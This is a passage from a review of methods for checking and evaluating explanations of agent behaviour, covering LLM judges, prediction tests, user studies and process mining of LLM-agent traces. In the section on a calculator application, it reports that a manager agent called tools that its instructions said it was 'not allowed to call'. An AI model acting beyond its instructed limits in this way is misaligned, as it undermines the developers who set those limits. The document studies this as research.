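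The published percentages also imply that the judge flagged about 34 of 86 explanations, including around 20 that people considered faithful. Nearly all of these false alarms came from the two competing methods, whose explanations hadn't been written from the checked report. The judge seems to have penalised them for differing from the report even where they agreed with the recording. Giving a judge a good reference makes it stricter, but it then measures agreement with the reference.

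*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines biases that sway these judges, including prestige, authority, verbosity and bandwagon effects. A judge's stated reasons don't necessarily reveal such a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) concludes that judges often decide consistently but for "inconsistent and unacknowledged reasons". A judge's justification of its score is therefore another explanation that somebody would have to check.

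### Can a reader predict the agent?

All the methods so far compare the text with a record or a reference. An explanation can pass them all and still be wrong about the agent, because the record may lack the real reason. In a prediction test, someone reads the explanation and predicts what the agent will do in a new situation, and the agent is then put in that situation to check the prediction. Researchers call the property being tested counterfactual simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the prediction.

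A good score means little without a comparison, because many actions are easy to guess. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor *P* answer twice. Write *x* for the original situation, *y* for what the system did there, *e* for the explanation and *x*′ for the new situation. The two predictions are

*P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′) and *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′),

and the explanation is useful if the second is right more often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also measures accuracy against a baseline without the explanation, and finds that language models' explanations of themselves do help.

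For the parcel robot, a tester could place somebody in the corridor in half of the new runs. A reader with no explanation knows only that the robot sometimes waits, and might predict its behaviour correctly in six runs out of ten. A reader told that "it waits when somebody is in the corridor" should be right nearly every time. The explanation "it waits to let its battery cool" would not improve predictions unless the battery happened to be hot whenever the corridor was occupied.

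The new situations must be ones where the answer is known. *Would this change your answer?* establishes the answers by experiment. In one case, a language model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, and the suspected cause was two parameters misleadingly named "max" and "min". After a program renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. This shows that the claim "renaming the parameters would change the answer" is true, without anyone having to judge the explanation. The test also includes false claims, based on changes that looked promising but shifted the behaviour by no more than 15 percentage points. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help a predictor tell the true claims from the false ones, although all three had been useful in earlier tests on models with artificially implanted quirks.

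### Right predictions from wrong reasons

If people walk through the robot's corridor only when the shift changes, "it waits at the change of shift" predicts every ordinary run as well as "it waits when somebody is in the corridor". *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated credit scores, for which the true formula is known. Five different models all learned to predict the scores accurately. In the true formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than missed payments, but for two of the five models, a standard explanation method ranked missed payments higher.

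Li also proves a result that is helpful for designing tests. Suppose that an explanation predicts almost as well as the truth in ordinary cases, with a difference in error of at most ε₀, but that there is a group of cases in which its error is higher by δ on average. If a tester replaces a share λ of the ordinary cases with cases from this group, the explanation's extra error is at least

λδ − ε₀.

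If the shift explanation fails 80 percentage points more often than the true one when somebody is in the corridor at another time, and ε₀ is 2%, then a test in which half the runs are of this kind produces a gap of at least 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.38. It helps to write down the rival explanations first and then test the situations in which they disagree, because a random sample of ordinary runs may not contain any.

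### Training an explainer to be predictive

If explanations can be scored by how well they predict behavior, those scores can also be used to train a language model to write better ones. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'." This would be a poor rule to follow, but if it is true, it is an excellent explanation because anyone can use it to work out when the model will refuse too much or too little.

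In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer this way for StarCraft II and other tasks. The explainer receives a description of the situation but not the agent's decision, so it can't just restate the decision. Other language models read its explanation and estimate the probability of each possible decision. The explainer's reward depends on the probability they give to the agent's actual decision, with further rewards for each sentence that raises that probability. Because these estimates contain errors, an additional network is trained to smooth them out.

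Afterwards, GPT-4o inferred the agent's StarCraft decision from the explanations in 76% of cases. Accuracy was 64% when the training had used the readers' raw estimates, and 72% with the best of the other training methods. Some explanations stated the decision, but masking those statements lowered accuracy only to 74%.

The main comparison doesn't include GPT-4o's accuracy without an explanation, so it is hard to say how much the explanations contributed. The training reward is a deeper problem. An explainer that can't see the decision has to predict it first, and it is then rewarded for any argument that leads the reader to the same decision, even if the agent had a different reason. Suppose the agent trains marines out of habit. If the explainer has learned that the agent trains marines and that readers find talk of an attack convincing, it will write about an attack. In the medical and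 legal examples that Yang and colleagues print, the decision to be explained is the correct answer to an exam question, so explaining it amounts to solving the question.

Training an explainer to score well with a particular set of readers also makes its score with similar readers a weaker measure of its quality, so testers need different readers and new situations.

### A combined procedure

An analyst who has the log, the process model and a working copy of the agent could check an explanation as follows:

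1. Split the text into single claims, and keep the original sentence beside each one. Mark whether it is about a step, a count, an order, a necessity, a reason or something that never happened.
2. Look up steps and counts in the log with ordinary code. In M2-PALE, this would have caught the advice to White to move piece 2 left and up, a move White never makes in the printed data.
3. Test claims about order and necessity on the process model with a logic checker, and on the log as well. If the two disagree, report the claim as a statement about the recorded runs only.
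4. Take claims about reasons and untried alternatives to the agent, by changing the situation or the rewards and running it again. If that isn't possible, delete the claim or mark it as a guess.
5. Have a language model compare the final wording with the list of checked claims, to find phrases such as "in order to" that slipped in during rewriting. Have a person grade a sample too, including explanations with real errors and not just planted ones.
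6. Give the text to readers who haven't seen the agent, and measure how much it improves their predictions in situations chosen to separate rival explanations.

Following this order saves effort, because the early steps take little work and remove claims that would take much more work to test later. Most of GPT-5's text about the checkers player would need step 4, because its main claims are about what caused a move and what the player had dismissed. No study described here has combined all six steps.

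The full procedure can't establish that an explanation is complete. It starts from the sentences in the text, so it reveals a missing reason only if the omission makes someone's predictions wrong. It also can't distinguish two reasons that coincide in every situation the testers can create. Claims about a single past decision are even harder to check if the agent chooses partly at random, as a tree search does, because rerunning it may produce a different search and move. If the robot's maker has replaced its software since last month, an explanation of why it waited then can match every surviving record and still be wrong.

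## Do these explanations help people understand the agent?

An explanation can pass every check against the log and the agent and still not help the reader. Researchers usually measure understanding by asking people to predict what the agent will do. They also ask how satisfied people are with the explanation and how much they trust the agent, but these questions have no right answers, and high ratings often don't coincide with accurate predictions.

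### Causal explanations of a StarCraft II player

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models on 120 people in four groups of 30. These models follow an action through a hand-drawn causal graph to the reward. Everyone watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. One group received no explanations. The other three could ask why the agent did or didn't do something, and each answer came with a picture of part of a graph. Two of these groups received causal explanations, and one of the two got a more detailed version that included smaller actions. The third received statements that an action was likely to increase some relevant variable.

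Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given the relevant variables or no explanation, while people given the detailed version did not. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and the group without explanations did barely better. The causal group predicted about 68% of clips correctly and the group without explanations 53%, a difference of roughly one clip in eight.

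Half of the clips could be explained by reusing a causal chain from the training clips with different numbers, and the other half required people to combine several chains. People did only slightly worse when they had to combine chains, which suggests that they had learned more than a list of cases. But they had seen the graph as well as the sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have learned from the sentence alone.

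On a five-point scale, people rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant variables for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. The difference was smaller and not significant when they rated how well they understood the agent. So the people who predicted the agent better did not clearly feel they understood it better.

Trust did not differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. If it isn't trustworthy, a good explanation should lower trust by helping people see the agent's weaknesses. A rise in trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality unless the researchers know how much trust the agent deserves.

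### Distal explanations in three scenarios

The same team tested distal explanations, which add a later action that the present one makes possible, in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The 90 participants each worked through three scenarios built with StarCraft II:

- In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and attacks an enemy.
- In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and flies it home.
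- In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each control one side of a divided map. Together they put up a series of structures, which finally lets them create an elite unit that the participant has to transport to a base.

Each participant received no explanations in one scenario, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. Each combination of scenario and explanation condition had 30 participants, who each answered four questions about new clips. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

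| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 |

(The paper also gives the causal figure for the adversarial scenario as 50%, but its test statistic matches 53%.)

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal ones only in the collaborative scenario. The differences between distal and causal explanations in the other two scenarios, seven and nine points, may still be real, since with so few participants the results are compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of nearly 20 points.

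People's ratings followed a similar pattern when they compared the two kinds of explanation. In the collaborative scenario, about 40% gave distal explanations the top mark for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understanding, compared with about 20% for causal ones. The ratings did not differ significantly on any of these measures in the rescue scenario, and differed significantly only on sufficiency in the adversarial scenario.

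Across scenarios, however, higher ratings did not correspond to more accurate predictions. Distal explanations received top marks most often in the adversarial scenario (46% to 56%), where people's predictions were least accurate, and least often in the rescue scenario (29% to 35%), where 80% of predictions were correct.

### Acting with the agent

The paper does not explain why distal explanations helped so much more in the collaborative scenario, but the task suggests a possible reason. An observer can often predict an agent from its habits, for example by noticing that it attacks whenever it has many marines. A partner, however, has to choose an action that fits what the agent is doing, and so needs to know what the agent's current action makes possible and what is still missing.

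Suppose someone working with the parcel robot sees it fetching the key. If they are told "It is fetching the key so that it can open the door", they have time to move a trolley out of the doorway. "It wants the parcel" is also true, but it wouldn't help them decide what to do now.

The experiment can't confirm this answer, partly because the collaborative scenario changed the question as well as the task. Participants there answered "What would you do next?", while in the other scenarios they predicted what the agent would do next. If the structures have to be built in a fixed order, an explanation that names the next step may nearly tell participants the answer. That would still be useful to a partner, but people could benefit from it without understanding why the agent acts as it does.

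Unlike causal explanations, distal explanations named a later action and took their reasons from a decision tree that imitates the agent. A third version, with the tree but without the later action, would have shown which of these two differences mattered.

Prior knowledge is another possible reason. The paper mentions that common sense may have helped people in the adversarial and rescue scenarios, which would leave less for an explanation to add. This fits the rescue scenario, where people got 62% right without an explanation, but not the adversarial scenario, where they got only 38% right, little better than guessing among three actions.

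*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) provides some support for the importance of enabling actions, though it tested explanations of a different kind of team, in which several agents work together. People answered questions about the agents better, and gave higher ratings, when the explanations included how one agent's tasks depended on another's than when they described each agent separately. But the better explanations also distinguished certain facts from uncertain ones, so the dependencies may account for only part of the improvement.

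Information about the future can help observers too. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They gave 100 people explanations of single decisions and asked which goal the agent had.

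| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The two forward-looking explanations did best, but the best one was a video, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of content from the effect of medium. The expected rewards helped with only one goal, losing a life. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign. For the other three goals, they were close to guessing.

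When people had only a sentence about the agent's next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although the two answers were correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was pursuing a sensible goal. If so, readers share the bias that led GPT-4 to infer that a rescue team was rescuing when it was searching, and they are unlikely to correct that kind of mistake in a written explanation.

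### Better predictions without a preference

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations of the rescue team on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched a medic or an engineer move through the rooms, without knowing its strategy, and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation and predicted again. There were four kinds of explanation:

- text that a language model wrote from a path through a decision tree
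- text that it wrote from raw sequences of situations and actions
- the decision path itself, turned into a list of sentences by a template
- text by a human expert

People predicted significantly better with the language model's text from the decision path than with its text from raw sequences, the template or no explanation. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix assign the odds ratios, about 14, 18 and 4, to different comparisons. Even an odds ratio of 4 would be a large effect, since it raises somebody who is right half the time to 80%.

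The comparison with the template matters most for deciding whether a language model is worth using, because both explanations came from the same decision path. Summarizing a long list of conditions in a few sentences about the agent's goal evidently helped people use the information.

There was no significant difference between the language model's text and the expert's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two were on a par, but the test could have missed a considerable difference. The test depends only on the cases in which a participant was right with one text and wrong with the other, and there were only 16 of these. The reported result corresponds to a split of ten to six, and a significant result would have required at least 13 to three.

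The instruction to predict the agent's move "based on the explanation provided" may also have enlarged the gains. A participant who followed it would predict the wrong move when given a misleading explanation, even after guessing correctly without it. The experiment therefore measured how well the explanations indicated the next move, which isn't quite the same as how well people understood the agent.

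In a separate task, participants chose the more helpful of two explanations shown side by side. They clearly preferred the language model's text to the template. They had no significant preference between the text from the decision path and the text from raw sequences, although the decision-path text had led to much better predictions. They also preferred the expert's text, although it had not led to significantly better predictions. If Zhang and colleagues had measured only preferences, they would have missed the main advantage of their method, which was that it improved people's predictions.

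### Errors that readers miss

Participants in both tasks also marked anything in the explanations that seemed false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations, so developers have to prevent them at the source.

The study did not show that participants could detect errors, but it did not rule this out. The odds of a participant marking an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained a hallucination, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 10. Participants had also been trained on an example and knew that some explanations were wrong, so they were better placed to notice errors than someone reading an explanation during an ordinary working day, who has less reason to look for them.

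Hallucinations did not significantly reduce the accuracy of people's predictions, just as they hadn't for GPT-4. But such errors could still matter to a rescuer who wants to know which rooms still contain victims.

In the interviews, some participants noticed that an explanation written from raw sequences didn't fit the agent's strategy, but still liked it at least as much as the correct one. They argued that it could have been right for an agent with another strategy. They were judging whether the explanation gave a possible reason for the move rather than whether it gave this agent's reason. Better error detection would not have helped them, because they had already noticed the mismatch.

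### What ratings of business explanations show

Fahland and colleagues used only ratings. They asked people to judge GPT-4's explanations of business processes alongside a correct explanation written by the researchers, and analysed 47 responses. In two cases, some participants read an explanation that GPT-4 wrote using a process model and a causal graph, and the others read one it wrote without the graph. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

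| Case | Rating | Without causal graph | With causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fines | Faithfulness | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| Parking fines | Ease of interpretation | 3.63 | 2.56 |
| Loan approval | Faithfulness | 3.62 | 4.05 |
| Loan approval | Ease of interpretation | 3.25 | 3.31 |

Only one of these differences is significant on its own, the loss in ease of interpretation for parking fines. (These figures follow the paper's table of groups. Another passage swaps the two groups for parking fines, which would reverse both differences.)

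The paper nevertheless reports that causal input improved perceived faithfulness once the analysis included trust and curiosity. But the test behind this claim covers causal input, trust and curiosity together, so it can be significant even if causal input had no effect. In the loan case, people who trusted the language model more rated its explanation much higher, and this alone could account for the result.

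The study also used only one text per version, so clumsy wording by GPT-4 could have lowered a version's ratings for reasons unrelated to the causal graph. Several texts per version would have separated the effect of the graph from that of the wording. Participants didn't have to predict or decide anything, so the study doesn't show whether readers of either version understood the process better.

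### Confidence without accuracy

SySLLM summarises an agent's whole behaviour in prose, and its user study measured both opinions and performance. Admoni and colleagues compared its summaries with those from HIGHLIGHTS, an established method that shows people a video of selected moments. The 192 participants first watched a long video of an agent that had to unlock a door, then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on every measure, and 75.5% thought it better for understanding the agent.

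Next, each participant received either text or video summaries and had to match them to the right agent, choosing from three short videos each time. One agent headed efficiently for its goal, one acted at random and one could see only nearby squares. People did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, and accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any agent. Readers of the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent. The results support only the first part of the abstract's claim that the text summaries matched or surpassed the videos on this task.

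Participants' comments help explain the preference. One called the information in the summary "objective", in contrast to their own "subjective" interpretation of the video. Another had noticed the agent turning for no apparent reason and was pleased that "the summary explains why". But the summary is also an interpretation, which a language model produced from captions of the agent's behaviour. Because it saves people the work of interpreting, they may mistake it for better evidence.

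Other experiments have found the same gap between confidence and accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people thought they understood an explanation and how often they identified the goal. When the explanation was a sentence about the next action, people's more confident answers were less accurate.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted a language model's answers with and without seeing the model's explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700.

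People can even be satisfied with an explanation that has no useful content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but are empty. It found no significant difference in satisfaction. The paper concludes that quality doesn't affect satisfaction as long as an explanation seems relevant. That conclusion is too strong, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that quality has no effect. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat high ratings as evidence that an explanation informs anyone.

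### Useful and false

Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanations are not guaranteed to match how the agent decides. In their view, an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and the faithfulness needed depends on the purpose and the audience. Like Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, they point out that people manage with rough explanations of one another.

A complete account of a neural network's calculation would be true but help almost nobody. Every usable explanation leaves things out, and the experiments show that people can predict an agent's behavior well from an imperfect text.

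But as the shift change example showed, a false reason can predict behavior as well as the true one while the two occur together, and relying on it can be dangerous when they no longer do. Suppose, contrary to the earlier examples, that the parcel robot waits when its battery is hot. The battery gets hot in the afternoon, when people also use the corridor, so workers believe the robot waits for people to pass. One morning, when the battery is cool, someone steps in front of the robot expecting it to wait, and it keeps moving.

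Nothing in the earlier runs would have warned the workers, and they would probably have liked the explanation, since a considerate robot would wait for people. An explanation can therefore be called useful only for predicting this agent in situations like those in the test. Zhang and colleagues tested people on agents that followed the same few strategies in the same kind of building, so their results don't show how well the explanations would work elsewhere.

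The purpose of an explanation matters as much as the situation. A false explanation may have predicted the robot correctly every time and still fail as soon as someone uses it to change the robot's behavior or investigate an accident. If an engineer who wants fewer waits believes the explanation about people, they will reroute the staff, and the robot will go on waiting every afternoon. An accident investigator could be misled in the same way, because they need to know what actually made the robot move.

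### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested text generated from a discovered process model of a game-playing agent. Qian and colleagues evaluated M2-PALE without participants, by replaying games on its nets. The closest studies each met only some of these conditions. Fahland and colleagues used discovered models of business processes. Zhang and colleagues explained agents in a game-like world using a decision tree that contained the conditions for each action. The distal explanations for StarCraft II came from a causal graph that people who knew what each action made possible had drawn.

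The positive results may not apply to a net like M2-PALE's, because it contains neither those conditions nor a reliable account of what one move enables. To test this, researchers would need to have people predict the checkers player's moves in new positions, and compare groups that had read different texts. One group could read GPT-5's text about the player, another the same kind of text about a program that moves at random, and a third only the rules of checkers. If the second group predicted the player's moves as well as the first, the benefit would come from general advice about checkers, and the process model would have contributed nothing that readers could use.

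## Does the approach work when the agent is itself a language model?

A checkers player with three pieces chooses from about a dozen moves, so its log is easy to label. An agent built on a language model reads a request, then repeatedly writes a message or calls a tool, such as a database search, and reads the result. Its trace is a list of messages, and two runs of the same task rarely contain the same words. An analyst therefore has to label each message as one of a small number of activities before any discovery algorithm can use the log.

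### From messages to activities

Cho and colleagues use fixed rules to assign an activity to each message. If a message calls a tool, the activity is the tool's name. Otherwise the activity is taken from an action label or a command, or, if the message has neither, from the sender and the type of content, such as "assistant: text". For SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, they sorted 175 different commands into seven groups such as "search" and "edit", which gave 24 activities once they added the message types. Their twelve datasets have between 6 and 42 activities each.

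This step discards a lot of information. The activity "Assistant: text" covers an apology, a refusal and a promise to pay compensation. Refunds of $5 and $5,000 are the same activity. Listing a folder and deleting it are also the same activity if the agent does both through a general command tool. As with the log in which every event was called "step", the fitness score doesn't reflect this loss. Fitness was still a perfect 1.000 when Cho and colleagues reduced SWE-agent's log to two activities, one for each sender, and they count this result as robustness.

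*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns recurring agent traces into fixed programs. In one task, an agent used a to-do list of songs to update a playlist. The exported log used the same name for showing a playlist, adding a song and removing one, and it left out the song identifiers. The log didn't show whether the agent had added or removed the songs, so the system declined to write a program. A language model asked to explain the same log would probably have written that the agent added them.

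These logs also contain a lot of clutter. El Yadouni and Li examined 56 recurring tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In the median task, 51% of calls only looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. Some repeats may have had a purpose, such as checking that a change had worked, but a process model built from the raw log would include the clutter as part of the agent's procedure.

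### One calculation, 290 runs

A language model can act differently each time it receives the same input. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, used process discovery to study this variation. They ran a small calculator application 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. The application consists of three agents: one breaks formulas down, one calculates with tools for addition, division and so on, and a manager delegates the work. Each activity in the log combines an agent with the tool it called. The researchers drew one graph with a heuristics miner and another with their method for finding causes from timestamps. (The earlier caution about turn-based games applies to the second graph, because each call tends to start once the last has finished.)

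The graphs showed two oddities. The calculator sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses because the language model had added parentheses to the formula, which originally had none. In most runs, the manager also did calculations itself, although according to its printed instructions it is "not allowed to call tools".

Fournier and colleagues want to separate variation that the developer intended from variation that the developer didn't. They call a split in the graph a decision point if the application's instructions provide for it, and a variation point if they don't. To classify a split, a program first writes it as a rule in words, such as "after the calculator divides, either the calculator or the manager adds." A language model then searches the instructions for a statement that matches or implies the rule.

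In the one printed example, the language model took the instruction to do multiplication first, then division, addition and subtraction to imply the rule, which would make the split intended. But it matched only the topic of the rule and missed the difference between the branches. Both lead to an addition, and they differ only in which agent performs it. The instruction doesn't mention this, as the researchers point out.

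Their next step is more convincing, because they changed the application and ran it again. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools made it calculate less but did not stop it. Stricter wording in the task and in the manager's description then stopped it. This shows that the wording affected the behaviour, which a graph of the original 290 runs could not have shown.

The paper also works out how many runs such a graph needs. To estimate the share *p* of runs that take a branch, within a margin *E* and with 95% confidence, an analyst needs

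*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

runs through the split. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached the split after division, and the printed figures fit a division of 108 to 14. That gives a margin of 5.7 percentage points, and a margin of five would take 157 runs. Rare branches need more. A branch that the agent takes 1% of the time has a 5% chance of staying unseen even after 298 runs through the split. After 122 runs, a branch could have a frequency of up to 2.4% and still be missing from the graph at that level of confidence. All of this concerns a single formula, and another input might produce other branches.

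### Building the automaton

Cho and colleagues condense the traces into a finite automaton, a set of states with labelled transitions between them. The parcel robot's ten runs illustrate the method.

1. Put all the runs into a prefix tree, in which runs share a path for as long as their steps agree. The robot's tree has 11 states, including the start.
2. Merge all states that the robot reached by the same activity. The three "door" states become one, and the tree shrinks to five states: start, key, wait, door and parcel.
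3. Delete every transition that occurred only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state. The robot's log has no such transition.

The result is the same directly-follows graph as the robot's, including the keyless run, except that a run may stop anywhere. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is classical. They add guarantees and a range of uses for agents built on language models.

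On the twelve datasets, which include coding, web browsing and customer service, the automata have 7 to 43 states. They can follow at least 99.7% of the steps in runs that were not used to build them. Their small size is less informative about the agents than it seems, because the method always produces one state per activity plus a start state, and the datasets have 6 to 42 activities.

Standard discovery algorithms did much worse on precision. The paper gives results for ten of the datasets:

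| Algorithm | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Miner | 0.05–0.63 | 0.00–0.33 |
| Heuristics miner | 0.95–1.00 | 0.20–0.80 |
| Inductive Miner | 1.00 | 0.10–0.46 |

Most of the nets that fit well therefore allow far more behavior than the agents showed. Cho and colleagues tested the automaton differently, by checking whether it rejects runs with random or shuffled steps. It rejected all the random runs and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones, but this test is very easy to pass. In SWE-agent's log, half of all steps are a single activity, the reply to each command. If commands and replies alternate, a shuffled run of 50 steps has about one chance in 60 trillion of still alternating, so a model that checked only for alternation would reject practically every shuffled run.

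The replies cause a more serious problem for explanation. Each state represents only the last activity, so after a reply, the automaton no longer shows which command came before it. Suppose the agent always runs its tests after an edit. The log contains the sequence edit, reply, test, reply, but the automaton has an arrow from "edit" to "reply" and arrows from "reply" to nearly everything. For the agent's own actions, this is close to a flower model. An analyst could avoid the problem by removing the replies or by naming them after the command they answer, though renaming them would make the automaton larger.

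### Predicting failure

Cho and colleagues also used the automata to predict which runs would fail. A program follows each run through the automaton and records how often the run visits each state, how long the messages there are and how many errors occur. It also calculates how surprising each step is, as −log₂ of the step's estimated probability. A classifier trained on these numbers gives each run a risk score.

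The classifier is evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On nine datasets with known outcomes, the classifier scored between 0.70 and 0.94, with the highest score on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company.

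Fitness alone scored about 0.50, so failed runs fit the automaton about as well as successful ones. The runs differ in how often the agent visits each state and what happens there. On SWE-agent, a classifier using counts and other statistics taken directly from the sequence of activities scored 0.79, while the same kind of classifier scored 0.81 with the automaton's features.

A good risk score also doesn't explain why a run failed. In SWE-agent, loops, where the agent returns to the same states, are a warning sign. Failed runs had 55 on average and successful ones 25. In WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs had more loops than failed ones (9.9 against 6.4). A language model given a graph with a loop is likely to write that the agent was stuck, which would often be wrong on the web tasks. Even in SWE-agent, failed runs may have had more loops because the tasks were hard,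 in which case breaking the loop wouldn't help.

A high score can be misleading when most runs fail. Of the SWE-agent runs that a simple loop-based alarm flagged, 85.9% failed, but so did about 84% of all runs.

### Giving the automaton to a language model

In another experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 mini predicted an agent's next step in customer-service tasks for a shop. It was right 27.6% of the time when it saw only the run so far, and 52.9% of the time with typical workflows that an earlier method, Agent Workflow Memory, had extracted from successful runs. Accuracy rose to 65.1% when the prompt contained a short list of the automaton's probable next steps and 15 most common continuations, but was only 52.2% when it contained the whole automaton. This result is relevant to M2-PALE, which gives its language model a whole net.

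The automaton beat the workflows on all eight datasets tested, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. But the short form nearly contains the answer, since it lists the next steps with their probabilities. A program can simply pick the most common one:

| Task | Language model with workflows | Language model with automaton | Most common next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, shop | 52.9% | 65.1% | 72.6% |
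| Customer service, airline | 56.5% | 57.3% | 69.2% |
| Customer service, telecoms | 28.5% | 45.6% | 61.8% |
| SWE-agent | 67.7% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| WebArena | 65.5% | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The last column comes from larger samples, so small differences mean little. On the customer-service tasks, though, the language model did clearly worse than the lookup. The 25.3-point gain came from a sixth dataset, SWE-smith, where both methods scored 100%. That score is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the next step in those runs is uncertain given the current one. The experiment shows that a language model can use transition probabilities, but it doesn't test whether the model can explain them.

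### One automaton for four language models

The customer-service tasks come from a benchmark that gave the same work to four language models from early 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the pooled traces of all four, and it replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. They conclude that the shape of the behaviour depends more on the surrounding software, tools and tasks than on the language model.

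The perfect score can't support this conclusion, because the method nearly guarantees such a score. The automaton contains every pair of neighbouring steps from the pooled log except some that occurred only once. Pooling the parcel robot's runs with a checkers player's games would also produce an automaton that replays both. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's traces and replay another's. Fitness was then 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for telecoms. So the models share most of their transitions, but the paper's statement that they differ "only in transition probabilities" is slightly too strong, unless the missing transitions are rare ones that happened not to occur in a smaller log.

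Much of the shared structure is turn-taking. A tool call leads to a result, and a message to the customer leads to the customer's answer, whichever language model is the agent. A language model describing this automaton in prose might write that the agent "consults the order details and then considers the result". That description would fit all four models, because the software around them returns a result after every call.

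The models differ in how often they make each choice, and pooling their runs averages those differences away. Suppose that after reading a reservation, one model asks the customer to confirm in 80% of cases and cancels at once in 20%, while another does the reverse. With equal numbers of runs, the pooled automaton gives both arrows 50%, which describes neither model. Separate automata would show the difference but not the reason for it. The second model might have interpreted the company's rules differently or put more weight on speed, and either would produce the same probabilities.

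The failure predictors also did worse when tested on a different model from the one they were trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.88. For the shop, the worst pairing of models scored 0.54, little better than guessing. An explanation of why one model's runs fail may therefore not apply to another model doing the same job.

### Following the values

Logs of language-model agents have one advantage over the checkers log. They usually include the arguments of each tool call, so an analyst can see when a later call uses something that an earlier call produced. For example, if an agent logs in to a payment app, receives an access token and sends it with a payment request, the login made the request possible. This is a real opportunity chain, and an explainer could cite the token as evidence.

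El Yadouni and Li accept a dependency only if a value in the later call must have come from the earlier one, after ruling out other sources such as the user's request. They tested a simple version of this rule, written as a program, on travel-booking dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies. Of the dependencies it reported, 93% were real, compared with 58% when they treated every pair of neighbouring calls as a dependency. The value-based rule had more information because the log marked which values were the same, and the dialogues came from templates, so the 93% may be lower for messier logs. Still, the 58% result suggests that an explanation may often be wrong if it takes an arrow between neighbouring steps to mean that the first enables the second.

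Even a proven dependency doesn't show that the agent had to take that route. In one payment task, the agents found the recipient through the payment app in two runs and through the phone's contacts in the third. Because their traces recorded only the routes the agents took, El Yadouni and Li first claimed that a program needed both. They withdrew the claim after running the alternatives and finding that the contacts worked in all three cases.

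### Mostly a search for faults

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of such logs. By the count of their tables, 47 of these mine the logs for conclusions:

| Purpose | Studies |
|---|---|
| Detecting abnormal runs | 9 |
| Diagnosing failures | 16 |
| Assessing the quality of a run | 13 |
| Assessing security and privacy | 9 |

The survey has no category for explaining why an agent acts as it does when nothing has gone wrong. Explanation appears mainly within failure diagnosis, where four studies locate the fault and also help people understand or repair it. Wang and colleagues classify the papers on the calculator and the automaton as ways of structuring logs, not of drawing conclusions from them.

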